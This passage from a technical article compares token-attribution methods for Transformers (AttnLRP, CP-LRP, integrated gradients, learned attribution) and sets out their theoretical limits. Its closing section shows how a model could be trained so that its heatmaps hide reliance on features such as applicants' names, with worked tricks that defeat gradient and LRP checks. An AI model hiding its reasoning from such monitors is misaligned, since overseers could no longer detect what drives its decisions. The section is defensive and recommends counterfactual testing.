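| Method | SST, correlation | SST, perturbation | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, perturbation |
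|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On the short sentences, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP did. You et al. attribute the gap to the two softmax errors described earlier (relevance for default weights and the straight-line approximation). They argue that the approximation fails when several logits are large but similar, because the attention then looks flat and the slopes hardly distinguish the tokens, even though removing any one of them could change the output substantially.

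To locate the error, they switched one layer at a time from AttnLRP's treatment of attention to CP-LRP's. On SST, agreement improved most around layers 6 and 10 of BERT's 12. When they switched layers cumulatively from the bottom up, agreement rose steeply from layer 6. Several of these middle and later layers have flatter attention, which fits the explanation based on slopes. In some early layers, AttnLRP's treatment did better.

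The experiment can't isolate the softmax completely because CP-LRP also sends all of an attention output's relevance to the values, while AttnLRP sends only half. Part of the gap may come from this halving. Before computing the correlations, You and colleagues divided each map by its total, which reverses every sign if the total is negative. In the two-token example, integrated gradients from the average baseline gives scores of −1.74 and 0.74, which total −1. These scores agree fully in direction with the raw leave-one-out scores, −3 and 1, but dividing them by −1 would make them disagree fully. Such reversals could explain some of integrated gradients' near-zero averages.

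Leave-one-out is a doubtful reference on long texts. In the IMDB perturbation test, it scored less than half as much as either LRP variant. It removes one word at a time from an otherwise complete review, where other words often express the same opinion, so a word the model uses can still score near zero. You et al. give a similar reason, that longer texts have more correlated features, for the small gap between the two LRP variants on IMDB. A correlation of 0.26 with leave-one-out therefore isn't strong evidence against a heatmap.

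CP-LRP also scored better than AttnLRP in the IMDB perturbation test on BERT, whereas AttnLRP scored better on film reviews with Llama 2. The different architectures may explain this, but so may the way tokens were removed. AttnLRP's softmax rule treats an attention logit of zero as neutral, and zeroing a token's embedding produces a logit of zero in Llama's first layer, whereas masking the token removes it from the softmax. Testing both removal methods on one model would show how much the choice between them affects the results.

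### Comparisons from 2026

Jantsch and colleagues tested their method, Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), on Llama 3.1 8B. They set the highest-scoring tokens to zero and recorded the probability of the correct next token, then repeated the test with only those tokens left. The table shows the area under the second test's probability curve minus the area under the first's, so higher is better.

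| Method | Factual statements | Question answering | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Gradient×Input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Averaged attention weights scored close to LTP in question answering, where the evidence is in one short passage, but well under half of LTP's score on film reviews. Raw attention can therefore be adequate for finding the passage that contains an answer but a poor guide to a judgement based on a whole text.

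The comparison includes neither CP-LRP nor AttnLRP, but for these results Jantsch and colleagues set LTP's adjustable weights to the same split as AttnLRP's. When they varied the balance on the factual statements, token scores were best with 50 to 70 per cent of the weight on the paths that carry content, such as the values, whereas CP-LRP corresponds to 100 per cent. This is indirect evidence in favour of AttnLRP's approach on Llama, though a direct comparison would be more convincing.

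Learned attribution takes a different approach and trains the scores to pass a removal test. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, apply it to a model's internal components, such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks. The language model stays frozen. At each training step, their method (MAttr) draws a random budget k and gives each component a mask value between 0 and 1:

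mask of component i = σ(sᵢ + c),

where sᵢ is its current score, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and the program chooses c so that the masks add up to k. For scores of 2, 0 and −1, a budget of 1 gives masks of about 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10, and a budget of 2 gives 0.93, 0.66 and 0.41. A component with a mask of 0.68 keeps 68 per cent of its own value and takes 32 per cent from a contrasting input. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to preserve the original prediction. Because the budget keeps changing, one set of scores has to work for small and large selections alike.

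Arora and colleagues report an average score of 5.6 on the hidden test set of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, versus 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark covers 12 model-task combinations. It keeps the top-ranked components, replaces the others with their values on a contrasting input, and measures how much of the original logit difference remains.

The size of that lead should be treated with some caution. The surviving difference can exceed 100 per cent when the selection leaves out components that opposed the answer, so the score has no upper limit. Arora and colleagues point out that large selections dominate the score and that even a random order scores about 0.25. They therefore added a measure that counts correct choices and gives more weight to small selections. On that measure, standard MAttr was either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the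 type of component. MAttr also trains on an objective very similar to the test, which gives it an advantage over methods that compute scores from a formula.

In the same study, AttnLRP ranked components similarly to MAttr and direct interventions. The weaker gradient methods agreed with MAttr about attention heads but not about feed-forward blocks. These results are useful evidence that AttnLRP works inside the network. MAttr learns one set of scores for a whole dataset, so it doesn't replace a heatmap for a single prompt. Its extended experiments used 5,000 training steps per task, while AttnLRP explains a prompt with one forward and one backward pass.

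### Choosing a method

AttnLRP has the best support for Llama-type models. It did best on Llama 2 and Llama 3.2 in tests with different assumptions, and the LTP results also favor it. On BERT and GPT-2, whether AttnLRP or CP-LRP does better depends on the test, so it makes sense to compute both and treat words on which they disagree as uncertain. Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they rest on different assumptions. CP-LRP and DecompX, for example, agree on BERT almost by construction.

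Because a benchmark average can't validate an individual heatmap, it helps to test the heatmap's main attributions with a few extra model runs. For "The pictures of Martha", replacing "pictures" with "picture" should sharply lower the logit for "do" relative to the logit for "does", while replacing "Martha" with another singular name should change little. Using plausible replacements keeps the text similar to the model's training data. Some low-scoring words are worth testing too, since a heatmap can miss evidence even when every word it highlights matters.

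| Method | Suitable purpose | Evidence | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Locating a passage that contains an answer | Close to LTP in question answering on Llama 3.1 | Same map for every target; weak when evidence is spread out |
| Rollout | A quick look at an encoder | Better than last-layer attention on ViT | Worse than random on Llama 2 |
| GAE | Models with cross-attention | Second to AttnLRP on Wikipedia text | Hides opposing evidence; distorts the sizes of scores |
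| ALTI-Logit | GPT-2-type models; effects of single heads | Best at ranking a verb's subject first on GPT-2 | Leaves out feed-forward updates |
| DecompX | Scores for all classes of a small encoder | Strong masking results on BERT | Needs a vector for every pair of tokens |
| Gradient×Input | A cheap point of comparison | Near random on Llama 2 | Loses relevance at normalisation |
| Integrated gradients | Comparing an input with a chosen reference | Mixed; varies with the settings | Depends on the baseline; many passes |
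| CP-LRP | BERT and GPT-2; scores that should add up to the target | Closest to leave-one-out on short texts | No relevance for queries and keys |
| AttnLRP | Llama-type and mixture-of-experts models | Led on Llama 2 and Llama 3.2 | Scores don't add up to the target; violates implementation invariance |
| Leave-one-out | Checking a few important words | Measures an actual change in the output | Depends on the form of removal; misses repeated evidence |
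| Learned attribution | Finding the components behind a whole task | Top of the component benchmark | Needs training; no heatmap for a single prompt |

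## What a list of token scores cannot express

Even when a program computes its attributions correctly and the same method does best on several tests of faithfulness, the result is still one number per token, for one input and one target. Some facts about a model can't be expressed in that form.

### Words that act together

The table describes an invented sentiment classifier whose output is 0 for neutral text and positive for praise. Either "superb" or "brilliant" is enough to make a review positive, "hidden" and "gem" affect the output only when they appear together, and "not" reverses the effect of "good".

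| Words present | "superb", "brilliant" | "hidden", "gem" | "not", "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A list of scores would recover a column if the scores of the words present always added up to the output. "Superb" and "brilliant" would each need a score of 1, but together they give 1 and not 2. "Hidden" and "gem" would each need 0, but together they give 1. "Not" would need 0 and "good" would need 1, but "not good" gives −1. The size of the mismatch is the interaction between the two words:

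f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither).

The interaction between the two words is −1 for "superb" and "brilliant", 1 for "hidden" and "gem", and −2 for "not" and "good". It is 0 for any sum of separate scores, so no choice of scores can reproduce these outputs.

An attribution method has to put the interaction somewhere. When both words are present, the methods do so as follows:

| Method | "superb", "brilliant" | "hidden", "gem" | "not", "good" |
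|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, 0 |

Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives the same scores as the Shapley values if the classifier computes the three columns as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, x₁x₂ and x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Each x is 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is absent.

Leave-one-out gives "superb" and "brilliant" no credit for a positive review that depends entirely on them. The Shapley values are the same for "superb" and "brilliant" as for "hidden" and "gem", so a reader can't tell from them whether deleting one word would leave the output unchanged or remove the whole effect. Shapley values also give "good" a score of zero in "not good", even though deleting it would raise the output from −1 to 0.

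### Can a Transformer add up word scores?

Attention makes interactions between tokens hard to avoid. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, proved that a one-layer Transformer without position embeddings can't compute a sum of word scores, whatever its parameters. Their argument uses texts that repeat a single token. Attention weights add up to 1, so averaging any number of identical value vectors gives the same vector. In the two-token example, token 2 alone gives an output of 5, and so would twenty copies of it. A sum of scores would change with every copy unless the token's score were zero.

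The proof covers encoders, decoders, multiple heads and scores that depend on a word's position. The only exceptions are constant functions and functions of the first token alone. The argument also extends to deeper models, because without position embeddings the repeated tokens keep identical vectors in every layer.

The result is weaker for models that put a fixed start token before every text. Suppose a head attends equally to the start token, with value (1, 0), and to n words, each with value (0, w), where w is the word's score. The average is 1/(n + 1) in the first coordinate and the sum of the scores divided by n + 1 in the second. A feed-forward network that divides the second coordinate by the first recovers the sum. Such a model can represent additive functions, though nothing in ordinary training makes it likely to learn them. In one example from a BERT film-review classifier, Leemann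 and colleagues found that the log odds (the difference between the two class logits) for two joined passages differed from the sum of their separate log odds. They also report that position embeddings don't change their findings on practical models.

The paper proposes a model called SLALOM, which gives each token two numbers. A token's value is its effect when it appears alone, and its importance sets its weight when it appears with others. SLALOM turns the importances into weights with a softmax and takes the weighted average of the values. The two-token example has exactly this form, with values of 1 and 5 and importances of ln 3 and 0. With these four numbers, SLALOM correctly predicts the output for either token alone, for both together and for repeated copies.

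SLALOM also handles "superb" and "brilliant", because the average of 1 and 1 is 1. But an average can't fall outside the range of the numbers it combines. "Not" and "good" have values of 0 and 1, so SLALOM can't produce −1 for "not good". It can't produce 1 for "hidden gem" either. Two numbers per token describe the competition for attention well, but they aren't enough to represent negation.

### Questions about small changes

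People often use a heatmap to answer other questions, such as whether slightly more of some feature would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a large class of attribution methods can't answer such questions reliably.

The single-input functions x and min(3x, 4 − x) are both 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 2 at the input x = 2, so any method with completeness must give the input a score of 2 in both cases. That score doesn't show that a small increase from x = 2 raises the first function and lowers the second. The plain gradient distinguishes them, with slopes of 1 and −1.

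The general theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader's conclusion as a statistical test between two kinds of model, such as those whose output rises with a feature and those whose output falls, and judge the test by the models on which it does worst. By this standard, a reader who has only the attributions generally can't do better than guessing.

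The proof assumes that a feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to behave one way near the input and another way further off, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size meet. This worst-case result does not establish how often the problem occurs, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets.

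In one example from medicine, researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule for a clinical trial had no effect on the measured survival benefit. This inference is unsafe because a feature can score zero and still affect the output, as "good" does in "not good".

The theorem doesn't apply directly to relevance propagation, whose scores can depend on how a network arranges its computation. If a network computes min(3x, 4 − x) as 3x − ReLU(4x − 4), then at x = 2 CP-LRP gives x a score of −2 and the bias a score of 4. The score for x has the correct sign here because it no longer has to equal the whole output. CP-LRP can still get the sign wrong. In the two-token example, it gives token 1 a positive score even though attending to it more would lower the output.

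Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, as in the replacement test for "pictures" and "Martha".

### Scores for pairs and groups

Another negative result, a theorem cited by You et al., is that no method that gives each feature one score can faithfully explain a polynomial whose inputs act together. In their example, the product of 2, 3 and 4, removing any one number lowers the output by 24, so the three leave-one-out scores add up to 72. Scores that add up to the output of 24 must therefore understate the effect of removing at least one of the numbers.

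*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features instead. It studies self-attributing networks, whose prediction is a sum of contributions that can also serve as the explanation. It shows that for a polynomial with m terms, scores for m groups are enough to exactly match the output as features are added or removed. The product needs only one group, with a score of 24. "Not good" needs a score of 1 for "good" and −2 for the pair, while "superb" and "brilliant" need 1 for each word and −1 for the pair.

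This guarantee holds only if the groups match the polynomial's terms. In a trained Transformer, nobody knows those terms in advance, and there may be far too many to list.

Scoring every pair avoids having to guess the groups. BiLRP, an extension of LRP that Eberle and colleagues published in 2022, does this for models that compare two inputs by the dot product of their vectors. It scores each pair of features, one from each input, such as a word in a search query and a word in a document.

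Applying the interaction formula to every pair of tokens in a language model's prompt means deleting the two tokens separately and together. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, so this takes 500,501 runs of the model, compared with 1,001 for leave-one-out. The same prompt has about 166 million triples, which is more scores than anyone could read, even with unlimited computing time to produce them.

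A faster option is to choose five important words from a heatmap and test only the ten pairs among them, which takes 16 runs. With a leave-one-out heatmap, "superb" and "brilliant" would never be chosen, because both words have a score of zero.

### From one sentence to the next

A heatmap describes a single input, so it does not establish a general rule about how a token counts. In the invented scores for "The pictures of Martha", "Martha" counts against a plural verb, but in "Martha and Anne do not agree", the same name is part of a plural subject and should count in favour of "do".

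The network computes new attention weights for every text, so relations between tokens change easily. If a different query swaps the two weights in the two-token example, token 2's contribution rises from 1.25 to 3.75 even though its value stays 5. In deeper layers, where the vectors are already mixed, the values change too. A relation that CP-LRP or a decomposition finds in one sentence depends on the weights that the method held constant for that sentence.

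Combining the scores from many inputs shows tendencies that one heatmap can't, such as which attention heads are usually important. But opposite effects can cancel out in an average. If "Martha" scores 0.7 in half of the sentences and −0.7 in the other half, its average is zero, the same as for a word that has no effect on the output. Averaging the absolute values shows that the name matters but not in which direction, so it helps to plot the scores separately for each grammatical construction.

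The average also depends on the texts. If a name appears mostly in good reviews, its scores may reflect the words around it and may change on other kinds of text. Even if the average is consistent, researchers would have to change the component that received the relevance to find out whether the model would fail without it.

### Relevance inside the network

Even a correct heatmap shows only which words mattered, not how the model used them. A high score for "pictures" is equally consistent with a model that works out whether the subject is singular or plural and one that has memorised that "pictures" and "do" often occur together. Relevance propagation partly addresses this, because it assigns relevance to every neuron as it works back from the output to the tokens.

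Achtibat and colleagues used this to change the output of a small language model, Phi-1.5. Given "The ice bear lives in the", the model predicted "Arctic". They ranked the feed-forward neurons by AttnLRP relevance, and neuron 3948 in layer 17 stood out. They collected the Wikipedia sentences that activated it most, which were about cold weather, and ran AttnLRP on the neuron's activation to see which words were responsible. They then compared the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream with the output matrix, and found that the vector promotes words such as "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing".

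A different prompt, "Children love to eat sugar and", led to a neuron for sweets in layer 18. With the cold neuron switched off and the sweets neuron strongly amplified, the model continued "Ice bears live in the" with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a neuron for dryness instead changed the answer to "desert".

These interventions confirm that the neurons can steer the output towards the topics their relevance suggests. They don't show that the cold neuron was necessary for "Arctic", because the reported output resulted from two changes made at once. A neuron that promotes words about sweets might also produce a candy store in an unrelated sentence if someone amplified it enough. Achtibat and colleagues give a few prompts and no success rate.

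Activation patching is a more systematic check, but it would take a separate forward pass for each of the more than 450,000 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once by multiplying each neuron's gradient by the difference between its activations on two inputs. Relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces the ordinary gradient with one that follows the LRP rules.

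The capped version of the two-token example shows why this can help. The cap reduces 2 to 1. Replacing the 2 with 0 lowers the capped output by 1, but the gradient above the cap is zero and predicts no change. LRP's slope of 0.5 correctly predicts a drop of 1. If the replacement is 1.5, the capped output doesn't change, but the LRP slope wrongly predicts a drop of 0.25. The method is an approximation, but Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) report in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* that it estimates patching effects in language models better than raw gradients do. Jantsch and colleagues list it among the methods for finding circuits, the sets of components that together produce a behaviour.

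Ernst and colleagues also show where such estimates fail. They wanted Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) to translate English words into French without worked examples in the prompt. For each coordinate of the attention heads' outputs, which they call a neuron, they measured how much its average activation changed when the prompt contained ten examples. They multiplied this change by the LRP-modified gradient to estimate the neuron's effect on the correct answer's logit.

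They then changed some of the 16 neurons with the highest expected effects, and some of these lowered the logit they were supposed to raise. Neurons in different layers also interacted, so the best strength for one depended on the strength of the other. Token scores have the same difficulties with "not good".

The method repeatedly recalculates the effects while adjusting which neurons to change and by how much. Across 12 tasks and three models, changing between 1 and 64 neurons was typically enough to make the model perform the task. This supports using relevance to find a starting set of neurons, provided that later steps test and correct that set.

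### Neurons for particular languages

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, used relevance from many texts to look for feed-forward neurons that specialise in English, Chinese or Vietnamese. For each neuron in Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), they collected its relevance on texts in each language and computed the kurtosis of these scores,

kurtosis = mean of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴,

where μ is the mean of the relevance scores R and σ is their standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few texts have far more extreme scores than the rest. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the others has a kurtosis of about 98, while one that alternates between 0 and 1 has a kurtosis of 1.

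Kurtosis does not depend on the overall size of the scores. If the neuron's relevance on that one text were 0.001, the kurtosis would still be 98. Kurtosis can also miss a neuron that contributes about equally to every Vietnamese sentence. Le and Li therefore treat the selected neurons only as candidates and test them by setting their outputs to zero. The table shows the model's accuracy, in per cent, on a multiple-choice test in each language.

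| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| English set | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Chinese set | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Vietnamese set | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random, same number as the Chinese set | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

The Vietnamese set has the clearest effect. Without it, accuracy in Vietnamese falls below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers. But the model also loses about half of its margin over guessing in English, so these neurons do much more than process Vietnamese. Without the English set, the model loses about half of that margin in English and three quarters in Vietnamese.

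The Chinese set fails the test because removing it lowers the Chinese score by 1.6 points, while removing the same number of random neurons lowers it by 3.1 points. Le and Li say that their method consistently beats random masking, but this row of their results contradicts that claim.

They also removed the same neurons from the chat version of the model without selecting them again. Removing the Vietnamese set lowered accuracy from 40.7 to 28.7 per cent in Vietnamese, but only from 47.2 to 44.3 per cent in English. This is better evidence of specialisation than the results from the original model. But removing the English set still lowered accuracy more in Vietnamese than in English.

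### Changing relevance to reduce hallucinations

Models that answer questions about images sometimes describe objects that aren't there or overlook ones that are. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* found that such models often assign most of their relevance to the text of the question, and that this tends to be more pronounced in wrong answers. For each new token, the paper's method, LIME, searches for small additions to the keys and values that shift AttnLRP relevance towards the image. A penalty keeps the next-token probabilities close to their original values.

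On LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, the image's share of the relevance rose from 10 to 17 per cent. Average accuracy on three sets of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph rose from 79.8 to 87.9 per cent.

The researchers tested whether the change in relevance was responsible by varying which tokens gained or lost relevance and keeping the rest of the procedure the same. They used only questions about objects that were present.

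| Change in relevance | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 83.24 |
| Raised for random tokens | 83.35 |
| Raised for all image tokens | 90.44 |
| Lowered for all image tokens | 82.65 |
| Raised for the object's region | 92.12 |
| Lowered for the object's region | 79.82 |

The random control shows that not just any disturbance of this kind helps. But the correct answer to all these questions was "yes", so a change that only made the model answer "yes" more often would also have raised accuracy. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because there was also a gain in the main test, which included questions about absent objects.

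Lowering the relevance of all image tokens reduced the score by less than a point, while raising their relevance increased it by more than seven. If relevance accurately measured reliance on the image, a larger drop might be expected. The experiment shows that changes which raise image relevance can improve answers. It doesn't establish that low relevance caused the original mistakes, because the additions to the keys and values also change the computation.

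### Training a model to mislead its heatmap

LIME also demonstrates that relevance can be optimised like any other quantity a network computes. Someone could use this in training to make a heatmap look harmless. For example, a company might penalise a hiring model for assigning relevance to applicants' names without changing its decisions. Gradient-based scores can be manipulated in the same way.

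The risk differs between methods. Suppose the model in the two-token example adds 0.001 × sin(10,000 v₁) to its output. This term never changes the output by more than 0.001, but its slope can be as large as 10. For v₁ = 1, the Gradient×Input score of token 1 falls from −0.07 to −9.6. The CP-LRP score barely changes because CP-LRP distributes the term's tiny value rather than using its slope.

Now suppose the model instead adds

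10 × min(v₁, 0.5) − 10 × min(v₂, 0.5).

Whenever both values are above 0.5, the two parts are 5 and −5 and cancel. Both are constant there, so Gradient×Input doesn't change. But CP-LRP assigns 5 to token 1 and −5 to token 2, which changes its scores from (0.75, 1.25) to (5.75, −3.75) and reverses the ranking. The scores still add up to 2, so checking the total would not reveal the manipulation. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline has the same weakness, because the two parts go from zero to 5 and −5 along its path.

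LRP therefore resists some tricks that deceive gradients, but it is vulnerable to others that don't deceive them. Comparing both kinds of heatmap makes deception harder, but a developer could train a model to deceive both at once. A better check is to replace the name in an application with another plausible name and run the model again. If the model relies on the name, its decision can change, whatever the heatmaps show.
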